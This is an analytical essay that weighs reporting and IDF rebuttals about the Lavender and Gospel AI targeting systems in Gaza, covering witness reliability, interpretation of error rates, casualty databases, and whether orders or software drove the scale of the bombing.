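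In the film's first weeks, few people could judge any of this for themselves. C21Media's *The Guardian to release Gaza doc for free on website* (2026) reports that the Guardian then announced it would put the film on its website from 7 December. That release lets viewers who know Hebrew check the subtitles, but not the witnesses.

### The IDF's seven points

The IDF's detailed reply came on 1 October 2026, after a military representative had attended a public screening in Bologna. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists its seven points, which are roughly these:

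1. Binding directives distinguish between operatives and civilians and prohibit intentional strikes on civilians.
2. The IDF never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that number.
3. AI has never independently selected targets. Authorised intelligence officers identify them, professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide.
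4. Binding directives never gave automatic authorisation for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.
5. Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a database of targets approved for attack.
6. Binding directives do not allow anyone to treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard civilians who remain.
7. The IDF assesses the aftermath of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

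Three of the seven points, on distinction, fixed numbers and evacuation warnings, describe what the IDF's directives require rather than what its forces did. The point about AI describes practice, but it again depends on what the IDF means by "identify". In the reply as Ben Kimon and Fabian report it, the IDF does not say how long officers spent on each name or how many names they rejected.

The last point offers limited reassurance, because even 900 reviews would equal only 6 percent of the 15,000 targets that the IDF struck in the first 35 days. The IDF also says that several units tracked the results of strikes, so an attack may have been assessed without a full review. It does not say whether such assessments were routine when junior operatives were bombed at home, and Abraham's sources say the checks stopped for those strikes.

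According to Fabian, the IDF said that it does not "disavow deficiencies and errors that occurred during the war". This statement is compatible with much of what the officers describe, although the IDF would call it a departure from procedure and dispute the officers' view that it was the procedure itself.

### What the witnesses could know

A week before the IDF's detailed reply, a military official described seven stages of targeting in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The first five also appear in earlier defences of the process: analysis, verification, planning, legal review and the commander's decision. In the last two, someone checks new surveillance or intelligence just before the attack, and a separate unit assesses the result.

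The official said that all the interviewees had served in the first stage, and he gave a good example of how this could mislead them. An analyst sees a high estimate of civilian deaths and assumes that the strike went ahead on that basis, when planners later changed the weapon or the timing, or new evacuation data reduced the estimate. Something like this might explain the claim about 500 deaths. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* offers another possible explanation, pointing out that the New York Times reported 500 as a daily limit across many strikes.

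This objection affects some claims more than others. B. certainly knew how long he spent on each name, so his evidence about his own work is strong. He may not have known what a commander did with a name afterwards, so his evidence is weak on whether anyone caught his mistakes. The strength of the evidence from officers who said the army bombed houses when the target was out depends on how they got that information.

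The official's list also doesn't show whether anyone rechecks a target's identity after the first two stages. The final surveillance check might reveal that the target is the wrong man, but none of the last five stages is mainly meant to establish whether he belongs to Hamas.

The IDF's description of the witnesses has changed. On 11 September 2026, IDF spokespeople said nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the military. Three days later, according to The Times of Israel, the chief of staff ordered an investigation into the leaking of classified material used in the film, which suggests he thought at least some of the material was genuine. The official quoted by i24NEWS said all the interviewees worked in the first stage. By October, after the military's representative had seen the film, the IDF said only that the interviewees "usually" described the early stages.

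The Guardian replied that some of the 24 people took part in operations and in final authorisation. The Jewish Chronicle is very hostile to the film, but it rightly asks whether the claims about final decisions came from people who took part in them or from others repeating what they had heard. A list of roles spread across the whole group does not show who made those claims.

Anonymity is a weaker objection than the film's critics suggest, because an honest witness would have good reason to hide his name. The Washington Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after *NAZA* appeared, Netanyahu said he planned to revoke the citizenship of people who defame soldiers, and mobs gathered outside the Szor family's home. Still, readers cannot examine an anonymous witness's motives or find out whether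 he had already spoken to another newspaper.

Defenders of the IDF can speak more openly, and some have. Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel, has published a rebuttal based on strike discussions he experienced during the war. Sarit Zehavi, who according to The Jewish Chronicle helped develop the IDF's process for estimating civilian harm, argues in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* that the film-makers completely misinterpreted that process. Both have relevant expertise. But Zehavi's knowledge of how the process should work does not establish how every unit used it, and the discussions Miron experienced may not have included junior operatives.

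A rival documentary, *NAZA: The Real Story*, features open interviews with active intelligence officers and frontline commanders. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’* says the film concentrates on Hamas's use of civilian areas, the hostages and the risks of delivering aid. Those subjects have little to do with how officers approved Lavender's names. The witnesses' willingness to speak openly is also weak evidence that they are reliable, because an active officer risks far less by defending the army on camera than by criticising it.

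Because these accounts share authorship, they may rest on fewer witnesses than they appear to. +972 Magazine's 2023 report drew on seven people, Abraham's 2024 article on six and *NAZA* on 24. These groups may overlap, because the directors write in +972 Magazine that they had already published some of the film's testimonies in investigative reports. There could be as few as 24 different people instead of 37. Abraham also chose whom to quote in both the 2024 article and the film, so any mistake in how he understood the targeting process could appear in both.

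The Washington Post also reported that reviewers checked only whether a target was male, and that the rules were loosened in a similar way. Because different reporters did this work, it is better evidence than another interview by Abraham would have been. It would be stronger still if the newspapers could establish that they had not relied on the same people.

RUSI warned that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, and this applies to the military's account too. RUSI still considered some of the claims likely, because so many strikes in so short a time suggested that people had not thoroughly analysed every target and that lawyers had probably not examined every strike rigorously.

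RUSI's inference is reasonable, but inferences made from outside the military can be wrong. RUSI also saw no reason to doubt the IDF's civilian-harm estimates, because Israeli intelligence was so sophisticated. But a military with excellent data can still use a crude formula when it is in a hurry. Six months after RUSI wrote this, The Washington Post's source described software that made these estimates by counting phones.

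### Records that would settle the question

The IDF could resolve much of the dispute by letting outside investigators examine four kinds of records.

| Record | What it should show if the officers are right | What it should show if the IDF is right |
|---|---|---|
| Approval logs with times | Many junior operatives approved within seconds | Enough time for an analyst to examine each person's file |
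| Rejections at each stage, with reasons | Few names removed because of doubts about identity | Analysts and later reviewers regularly removed doubtful names |
| Orders of October 2023 | Permission to adopt Lavender's lists, or a lower standard of proof | A requirement for other evidence about each person |
| Files on individual strikes | Nothing beyond Lavender's output and a check that the target was male | Independent evidence dated before the strike |

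Besides the time between opening a name and approving it, the logs might show how often analysts looked at the information behind a prediction, if the software recorded when they clicked through to it. An absence of clicks would be strong evidence of cursory approval, though even many clicks would not show how carefully analysts read.

To interpret rejection rates, investigators would need to know the reason for each rejection, since reviewers may have doubted the target's identity or been concerned about civilians nearby. They would also have to compare the rates with the individual files, because a low rate could result from either careless reviewing or accurate software.

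The orders would show whether officers had permission for what they did. They could also settle the disagreement over how many civilian deaths were allowed. The IDF told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that its real thresholds were "much lower" than the film claimed, but did not give the numbers. Written orders would not include what superiors said on the phone or in an operations room, so the logs would still be necessary.

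Instead of reading tens of thousands of files, investigators could draw 300 approvals at random from strikes on junior operatives in the first three months of the war. If every file contained independent evidence that predated the strike, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one approval in 100 lacked such evidence. If 100 of the 300 files contained nothing beyond Lavender's output, the IDF could no longer dismiss the officers' account as the mistake of a few people who saw only part of the process. A sample from the whole war would be less useful, because the officers say the practice had stopped by April 2024.

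The IDF has good reasons not to publish files that would reveal its informants or surveillance methods, but investigators with security clearance could read them in private and publish only the totals. The Guardian also holds evidence that outsiders have not seen. If its leaked documents include the October orders, it could publish the relevant sentences without exposing a source, provided that more than a few people had access to them.

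## How often Lavender was wrong

The two public error rates for Lavender, 10 percent and 15 percent, both come from anonymous witnesses. The IDF has published neither an audit of the system nor its own error rate.

The 10 percent figure comes from the manual check of several hundred names that, according to Abraham's sources, led the army to adopt Lavender's lists. The 15 percent figure comes from the *NAZA* interviewee who spoke of 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers. According to The Times of Israel, he called it a margin of error. How it was measured is not public.

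The interviewee apparently used "margin of error" to mean the share of results that were wrong, not the statistical uncertainty around an estimate. If so, 9,000 to 10,500 of the phone numbers did not belong to Hamas members. The number of people wrongly listed could differ, because one man may have several numbers and a family may share one. The two error rates may also describe different months or cut-offs, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

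The IDF rejects the premise behind both, since it denies using AI to identify operatives. If Lavender only stores what analysts already know, it makes no guesses, but it can still contain false entries. The IDF says it verifies Lavender's data but does not say how many errors it found. If officers always followed the IDF's rule against relying on one tool, a false entry would mostly waste an analyst's time. Abraham's sources say they didn't have to follow that rule, which is why the error rate matters so much.

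### What "90 percent accurate" could mean

Fortune summarised the officers' claim as Lavender being only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. A reader could take this in at least three ways:

- **Precision:** 90 percent of the people Lavender flagged were militants.
- **Share of members found:** Lavender flagged 90 percent of all militants.
- **Overall accuracy:** Lavender was right about 90 percent of everyone it scored, including the people it did not flag.

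These numbers can be very different for the same system. Suppose software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members of an armed group. It finds 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical and do not describe Lavender.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
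| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The software finds 90 percent of the members, and its overall accuracy is nearly 99 percent. But only 27,000 of the 36,700 people it flags are members, a precision of 74 percent, so more than one in four are flagged by mistake.

This happens because non-members outnumber members by more than 30 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of non-members instead of 1 percent, precision would fall to 58 percent. For precision to reach 90 percent, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.3 percent of non-members. If it scored 2.3 million people, roughly the population of Gaza, and there were still 30,000 members, wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members would reduce precision to 54 percent.

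Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a list like this. Suppose the software flagged 37,000 people in the same population and all of them were civilians. It would be wrong about them and about the 30,000 members it missed, but right about the other 933,000 people, so its overall accuracy would be 93 percent.

The officers' figure is almost certainly precision, the share of people Lavender selected who were militants. Staff drew their sample from those people, so they could not measure how many militants Lavender had missed. Abraham also reads the figure this way, writing that the army knew in advance that 10 percent of the people it planned to kill were not in Hamas's military wing. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 errors.

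That estimate covers only people wrongly put on the list. It doesn't measure wrongful deaths, because the IDF did not attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his whole family.

The error rate is also a rough estimate. If staff checked 300 people, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so the list might contain 2,500 to 5,000 errors. Only a much larger sample would narrow this range substantially.

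A bigger uncertainty is how staff decided who was a militant. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the staff probably had little independent information about many of the people in the sample. Suppose they confirmed that 225 of 300 were militants, found that 25 were not, and could not decide about the other 50. If they left out the undecided cases, they would report 90 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 75 percent, if all 50 were civilians, to 92 percent, if all 50 were militants. Nobody has said how the staff treated undecided cases, or whether they used evidence that Lavender had not already used.

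It is also unclear whether they drew the sample before or after officers had removed women from the list. If they drew it before, the final list could have been more accurate than the sample suggested. If half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged in the illustration were women, listening for a male voice would remove 4,850 of them and raise precision from 74 to 85 percent. B. thought he added nothing as a human, but the usefulness of the check depended on how many women Lavender flagged. That number would have been very small if Lavender had already learned that nearly all known operatives were men.

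### A correct name with the wrong phone or house

A strike can hit the wrong person even if the name on the list is correct. A Lieber Institute article on facial recognition in Gaza says that Lavender reportedly also gives its users suspected members' phone numbers and home addresses. For an attack on a man at home, the name, phone number and address all have to be right. If each were right 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

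The 90 percent accuracy figure may therefore leave out the mistake that B. described as most common, in which an operative passed his phone to someone else. If staff checked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have marked such a case as correct, although the air force might then have bombed his brother. If they checked who was using the phone, the 10 percent error rate already includes these cases. Abraham reports that staff checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which suggests that they may not have checked who was using the phone.

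Voice or facial recognition before a strike could have caught some of these errors, but nobody has reported how often officers used either.

### Why the error rate could change

Even a perfect measurement in October 2023 would apply only to the list at that time. B. said that the army changed the cut-off and that the list peaked at 37,000 names, so the sample may have come from a shorter list with a stricter cut-off.

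Suppose that list had 20,000 names and 90 percent were correct, leaving 2,000 errors. The army then lowers the cut-off and adds 17,000 people with lower ratings, of whom only 60 percent are militants. This adds 6,800 errors, bringing the total to 8,800. Only 76 percent of the 37,000 names are now correct, but an officer who remembers the earlier check still believes the figure is 90 percent. If staff had instead sampled the longest list, later lists with a stricter cut-off would probably have been more accurate than staff thought.

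The error rate also depends on who counts as a member. One of Abraham's sources called this "a vague boundary" and asked whether a man who helped Hamas without a salary counted, or someone who had left the group.

If the staff who checked the sample used one of the broader definitions that B. remembered, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result. Suppose they judged 270 of 300 people to be Hamas operatives, but 45 of the 270 were civil servants with no military role. Precision would be 90 percent by their definition and 75 percent if only members of the armed wing counted. The difference matters legally because a civil servant who works for Hamas's government is normally a civilian. Abraham describes the sample as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which could include such a person.

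War makes old data less reliable, since people flee their homes and change phones. RUSI argues that a military should feed the results of its strikes back into its models, because otherwise the models repeat their mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. RUSI wrote about nine months into the war that it saw no indication that the IDF corrected its models while using them. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender, and the updates may include such corrections, but it gives no details.

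Abraham's sources say the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior operatives. If so, it lost much of the information it needed to correct Lavender. RUSI thinks the army could have verified deaths fairly easily using reports from journalists and Gaza's Health Ministry, as well as Israel's own surveillance. This evidence could show whether the intended man had died, but it would be much less helpful in showing whether he had been a militant, because the ministry does not separate fighters from civilians.

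Lists that Lavender produced later in the war may also have been more accurate than the one staff sampled. Israeli forces captured internal documents from Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and developers could have used membership records among them to correct the training data.

### The classified database of August 2025

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified database in which Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate records the deaths of militants. The database named 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the three outlets could not verify. The outlets obtained the totals, not the names or the intelligence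 about each person.

In May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. The Health Ministry's death toll was then about 53,000. If the 8,900 were the only militants killed, about 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

That assumption is weak because +972 Magazine's own sources said the database omitted militants whose bodies the army could not identify, as well as people who fought without formally belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share. The Health Ministry may also have missed many deaths, and counting those could raise the share.

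Israel Hayom (2025) accused the three outlets of distorting the data. An opinion piece in The Forward argued that the number of dead combatants might be closer to the 17,000 to 20,000 that Israel had claimed. The effect on the civilian share would be large:

| Militants among 53,000 dead | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Certain deaths in the database | 86% |
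| 8,900 | Certain and probable deaths in the database | 83% |
| 17,000 | Lower end of Israel's public claims | 68% |
| 20,000 | Upper end of Israel's public claims | 62% |

The lower figures for militant deaths are better supported. A source told +972 Magazine that the directorate attached a specific piece of intelligence to every death it considered certain. The 17,000 figure probably came from an older database at the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names and relied largely on reports from officers in the field. One intelligence source said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". But the directorate could count only the people it had identified, so the true number of dead militants is probably above 8,900. The Times of Israel reports that senior IDF officials have estimated two to three civilian deaths for every militant, which would make the civilian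 share 67 to 75 percent.

The IDF confirmed that the database existed but gave two different replies about its contents. When +972 Magazine and Local Call asked for comment in late July, the military described its count as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to rephrase its answer, called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not publish corrected figures or immediately explain the change.

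These figures suggest that Israel's own intelligence service could account for far fewer dead militants than the country's leaders claimed in public, which matters for judging how Israel fought the war. But they don't measure how often Lavender was wrong. Suppose the air force bombs 100 houses, and each strike kills a correctly identified militant and five of his relatives. Then 83 percent of the dead are civilians, although the software made no mistakes. The share would be the same if each strike killed only its target, and 83 percent of the targets were civilians the software had mistaken for militants.

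The death toll also includes people killed by ground troops, by shelling and in strikes unrelated to Lavender. Most of the 19 months it covers came after the period when, according to Abraham's sources, the army was bombing large numbers of junior operatives at home. Civilians continued to die in large numbers after the officers said this practice had stopped. About a year later, in the offensive that began in March 2025, about 94 percent of those killed were civilians, according to the Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), which used data from the conflict monitor Acled.

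The database gives another reason to interpret the officers' 90 percent figure as precision. If the database is roughly complete and the groups were about the same size in 2023, Lavender could not have found 90 percent of their members, because that would be almost 43,000 people and its list peaked at 37,000. This comparison fails if Lavender's list covered only Hamas.

The military could learn much more by comparing the names. If 33,300 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list also appeared in the captured membership records, that would support a precision of about 90 percent. Some of the remaining 3,700 might be members missing from the records, and some of the matches might be men who had left years earlier or who shared a name with a member. Analysts would still have to investigate a sample of both groups by hand, using evidence that did not come from Lavender.

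## Whether the machines or the orders set the scale of the bombing

People decided how many targets the army bombed and how many relatives and neighbours it was willing to kill along with each one. Even a perfectly accurate list of 37,000 militants would not have settled those questions. One explanation of the death toll in Gaza is therefore that human policy drove the killing and the argument about software is a distraction. The other is that Israel's leaders could not have carried out their policy on such a scale without machines to nominate the targets.

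### The order of 7 October 2023

Much of the evidence for the first explanation comes from a New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024. The newspaper reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Blum acknowledges this sourcing in *The Gray Lady’s latest anti-Israel hit job*, which attacks the article. Abraham's six witnesses were all intelligence officers, so the Times was probably better placed to learn what commanders could approve.

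Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports a newspaper's finding that, immediately after the Hamas attack, the military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets, even if a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. The order added thousands of militants and sites that had never been a priority, including the lowest-ranking fighters. Officers could now attack such a fighter at home among his family and neighbours, instead of only when he was alone outside.

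The military also removed its limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. Officers estimated the danger using a "crude statistical model", according to a description quoted by Nukta.

Without the daily limit, a ceiling of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike did very little to restrain the total. At 430 strikes a day, it would have allowed 8,600 deaths a day, which in less than a week would exceed the 45,000 people whom Gaza's health authorities counted as killed in the first 14 months. The real toll was far lower because it depended much more on the number of targets and the estimate of civilian deaths for each than on the ceiling.

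One case shows how much the rules could change the result of attacking the same target. In 2014 a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an attack after Israel gave warnings meant to protect civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. In 2023 the military struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Israel had known about him for at least nine years, so it probably did not need Lavender to identify him.

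Abraham's sources gave similar limits of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior operative and more than 100 for a senior commander. RUSI notes that American forces also set such a limit in Iraq and Afghanistan, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", but that Israel tolerated many more deaths than Western militaries do. The limit for junior operatives is fairly credible because two newsrooms reported nearly the same figure.

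People also chose where to attack the junior operatives and with what weapons, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed either choice. The officer A. told Abraham that the army bombed them in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option", because a family's house was easier to hit. The army reportedly used unguided bombs because it did not want to spend expensive ones on what an intelligence officer quoted by +972 Magazine called "garbage targets".

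Some Israelis have openly defended the toll. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in August 2025 Israeli television broadcast remarks in which Aharon Haliva, who headed Military Intelligence when the war began, called a high Palestinian death toll "necessary". The broadcast did not say when he made the remarks, so they are weak evidence of what he ordered in October 2023. Blum, a former adviser in Netanyahu's office, does not dispute that the order of 7 October existed, and thinks it sounds reasonable after a massacre.

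### What the thresholds did, according to the IDF

The IDF told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement. In its longer reply of January 2025, however, it rejected the impression that it had given "sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to the IDF, the numbers determined who had to approve a strike. Decisions on strikes with estimates above a threshold went to a more senior commander. A more junior commander could decide on the rest, but still had to assess whether each attack was proportionate and could refuse it. The IDF describes this as standard practice in western militaries.

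The two descriptions of the order are closer than the IDF's tone suggests, since the Times also reported that mid-ranking officers had received the authority to approve strikes. Such an order can lead to many more deaths without automatically permitting any strike. Suppose an officer has ten junior operatives to consider, each at home, with an estimate of 15 civilian deaths per house. If the threshold is ten civilian deaths per strike, a superior has to consider all ten strikes. If it is 20, the officer can approve or refuse all of them himself, and no superior has to review the 150 expected deaths.

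The IDF also says that its objectives "dictated" the scope and pace of the attacks. Earlier wars were meant to weaken Hamas, whereas this one was meant to dismantle it, and the IDF points out that the law does not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes. The IDF makes this argument to defend the campaign, but the argument also supports the view that policy set the scale, because on this account the pace followed from the government's aims.

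The reply says that aircraft release systems and pilot training can make unguided bombs precise. That may well be true, but precision only makes a bomb more likely to hit the intended house. If the army intends to hit a family home at night, an accurate bomb kills the family as well as the targeted person.

The IDF said it had never authorised an attack solely to kill one Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. The Times's figure of "as many as 100" is compatible with this, but a soldier's later account of a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp is not. On 31 October 2023 the air force destroyed several inhabited buildings there to kill Ibrahim Biari, a battalion commander in a tunnel underneath. The soldier, who took part in the strike, told Haaretz that intelligence staff had expected 250 to 300 civilian casualties, so the decision went to the chief of staff. The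 army replied that the expected number "was not in the hundreds" and that the damage exceeded its estimate, according to Anews' *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026). tio.ch's *«Dopo il 7 ottobre allentate le regole sugli attacchi ai civili»* gives the army's estimate as about 100.

Even if the soldier is right, the IDF could say that Biari was not the only target, because it was also attacking the tunnel and the men with him. Biari's rank is more revealing than the exact estimate, because the soldier said that only a few weeks earlier a battalion commander would not have counted as a target.

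According to the reply, three of the Times's interviewees said that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant just for being listed in Lavender. The IDF said it was unaware of such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks. It also stressed that the newspaper had not described this as a general trend. Three out of more than 100 interviewees is a small share, although many of the others may never have worked with Lavender. The Times is still the third newsroom to report that some officers accepted Lavender's output without other evidence.

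### The shortage of approved targets

The second explanation starts with a cabinet meeting on 9 October 2023. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, reportedly told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets in 48 hours. Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu then said he was not interested in targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings.

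Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) opens *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* with this exchange and credits the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Peoples Dispatch's *Bomb with everything you have* names the journalist as Nahum Barnea. The account was circulating by March 2025, when Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) repeated it and misreported 1,500 targets in two days as 1,500 a day. Although other outlets have repeated the quotation, it rests on what one journalist's sources told him about a closed meeting.

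In an opinion piece for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel writes that Israel committed genocide, which Israel denies, and that its leaders declared their intent from the start. In his view, AI supplied "the means" by finding people and places to strike faster than the old procedures could, and by making mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions that the army could defend legally. The IDF said it had struck 15,000 targets by 10 November, which Ben Daniel notes was more than twice as many as in all 51 days of the 2014 war.

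If Halevi's answer was accurate, it supports part of this argument. Even if he meant fewer than 5,000 targets on top of the 1,500 already struck, the military must have found or approved more than 8,500 of the 15,000 in the month after the meeting. That is about 265 a day, compared with the 100 a day Kochavi had boasted of in 2021. Some of the new targets needed no research, because ground troops and drone crews can call in a strike on fighters they see. RUSI thinks the IDF shifted towards such strikes as it ran out of targets prepared in advance.

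The pace of the bombing fits the essay less well. The air force said it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or more than 860 a day. If that count and the IDF's 15,000 are comparable, 11,400 targets remained for the next 31 days, or about 370 a day. So the bombing was fastest at the beginning, before the army, according to Abraham's sources, gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists. Using Lavender to nominate people in large numbers can't explain the opening pace, but it may explain why the pace did not fall much further once the prepared targets were gone.

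The shortage was probably worst for junior operatives. Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026) reports that about a year before the war, Military Intelligence recommended that its staff stop following anyone below brigade commander. Its leaders thought the new fence and underground barrier had made a large ground attack unlikely. The soldier whom Haaretz calls A, who was responsible for Hamas targets, said they had to start "almost from scratch" in October 2023. The army had begun hunting thousands of men it had very little information about, and software that can find people without a file on each of them is useful for that.

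The software may also have influenced the orders. Some of The Washington Post's sources, quoted by Slashdot, argued that automation enabled the military to accept more civilian deaths by making it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. The timing is some evidence against this, since the military issued its order within hours of the attack, about two weeks before it reportedly authorised the general use of Lavender's lists. But Lavender had existed since 2020, and commanders would have had less reason to permit attacks on every junior operative if they had expected to find only a few dozen.

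Faster nomination can increase the number of mistakes even if the software is more accurate than people. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) describes a paper in which Yagil Levy and Ori Schwarz of the Open University of Israel calculate that if AI reduces the error rate by 90 percent but the number of attacks rises 300-fold, mistaken identifications rise 30-fold. They also calculate that even at a rate of one civilian killed for every two attacks, 50,000 attacks would kill 25,000 civilians. The 300-fold increase is their illustration, not a measurement of what Lavender did.

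Neustein (2026), who defends Lavender in the op-ed *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, agrees with Ben Daniel that it was indispensable. She argues that analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of precise targets in a few weeks, and that Israel's allies were pressing it to finish quickly. Without automation, she writes, Israel would have had to give up on individual targets and flatten whole areas with less precise weapons. Ben Daniel, by contrast, thinks that Israel would have killed far fewer people without Lavender.

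### Which strikes needed which software

The counterfactual is easier to judge separately for each kind of strike. The last column is a judgement based on public accounts, because no records of how each target originated are public.

| Kind of strike | Where the target came from | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sites struck in the first days | Mostly the target bank from before the war | Most would probably have gone ahead |
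| Senior commanders | Files that analysts had kept for years | Nearly all would have gone ahead |
| Whole blocks above a commander's tunnel | A known man whose exact position was unknown | Would have gone ahead |
| High-rises hit to shock civilians | A policy that Israel had already followed in 2014 | Most would probably have gone ahead |
| New tunnels and launchers | Gospel, other image analysis, drones and troops | Fewer, and later |
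| Junior operatives at home | Lavender and phone tracking, with some names found by hand | Probably far fewer |
| Districts that ground troops demolished | Orders to clear an area | Would have gone ahead |

The first row needs a qualification. The IDF had used Gospel since 2021, so software had probably helped to fill the bank. The military said Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets by 2 November, but that figure doesn't show how many strikes depended on the system. At 430 targets a day, 12,000 is roughly every target the military had struck by then, so "helped" must include targets that analysts already knew about.

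The strikes on tunnels show how deadly a campaign could be when machines nominated almost none of the targets. Fifteen intelligence and security-service officers told +972 Magazine, for *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, that the army bombed residential areas intensively when it did not know exactly where commanders were hiding underground. The army authorised the deaths of "triple-digit numbers" of civilians in such attacks on senior commanders. This is close to the flattening that Neustein says automation helped Israel to avoid, and it happened while Lavender was available.

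Ground troops needed no list of targets to demolish buildings. In BHRRC's *Israeli soldiers report on the systematic deliberate flattening of structures across Gaza*, a soldier says that the main objective in March and April 2024 was destruction for its own sake. By July 2025, according to a UN satellite analysis that Ben Daniel cites, the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings, or about 78 percent of Gaza's structures. This figure includes demolitions, shelling and damage to buildings near a target, so it is a very poor measure of what Gospel or Lavender contributed, although Ben Daniel uses it to illustrate what AI made possible.

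The strikes on junior operatives best support the second explanation, but even there people produced some of the names. Reservists in the targeting directorate who had never served in intelligence searched for "the small fry", according to A's testimony in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. They marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or claimed to belong to the group. Another soldier, D, said the military even attacked Hamas drivers.

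How many names people could have found by hand depends on how much evidence they needed for each. At one hour a name, the 300 or so soldiers in the target factory could have listed 37,000 people in about 15 days. At two full working days a name, it would have taken them about eight months. With a low enough standard of proof, the army could have used people searching Facebook to do much of what Lavender did. Their list would have been different and probably worse, since many militants do not advertise their membership.

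Tracking the men by hand would have been harder. If one soldier could follow 20 phones at a time, following 5,000 men around the clock would take 750 soldiers in three shifts. Where's Daddy? may therefore have increased the number of strikes on homes more than Lavender did, although it has attracted less attention. The army could also have bombed the homes at night without tracking the men, accepting that many of them would be out.

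The orders and the software multiplied each other's effects. A hypothetical army knows 50 senior men, can find 1,000 junior ones by hand or 10,000 with software, and kills five civilians for each man it attacks. If it may attack only senior men, 250 civilians die with or without the software. If it may attack anyone, 5,250 die without the software and 50,250 with it. Of those deaths, 45,000 would not have happened without the software, and 50,000 would not have happened without the permission to attack junior men. These two figures add up to far more than the total, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each caused.

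The example is invented, but the difference it shows between the two causes is probably real. An army permitted to attack junior men at home could kill thousands of civilians without Lavender, whereas Lavender could add little if the army were allowed to attack only senior commanders. That is a good reason to rank the orders above the machines as a cause. Abraham wrote in 2023, in *Israel's calculated bombing of Gaza reveals mass murder intent*, a reprint of the first report on Gospel, only that wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths and AI together appeared to have contributed.

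The software's share of the bombing is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 15,000 targets were junior operatives at home or how many people died in those strikes. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the conflict monitor Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Matching those strikes to the IDF's records of who nominated each target would be a good start toward measuring that share.

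### Whether accepting a machine's output is human control

Even if orders set the scale of the bombing, the software could still have selected the victims. A commander who asks for 100 strikes on junior operatives tonight has decided how many houses the air force will bomb. If his officers take the 100 names from Lavender and check only that they are men, its ratings largely determine whose houses those are. Explaining the scale by orders therefore refutes the claim that the machines ran the war, but not the weaker argument that mass approval amounts to autonomy.

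The second explanation doesn't prove that the systems were autonomous either. The campaign also needed aircraft and bombs, and nobody thinks they decided to wage it. Ben Daniel treats AI as a tool for carrying out what ministers wanted, and his argument is about how much killing the tool made possible, not who made the choices.

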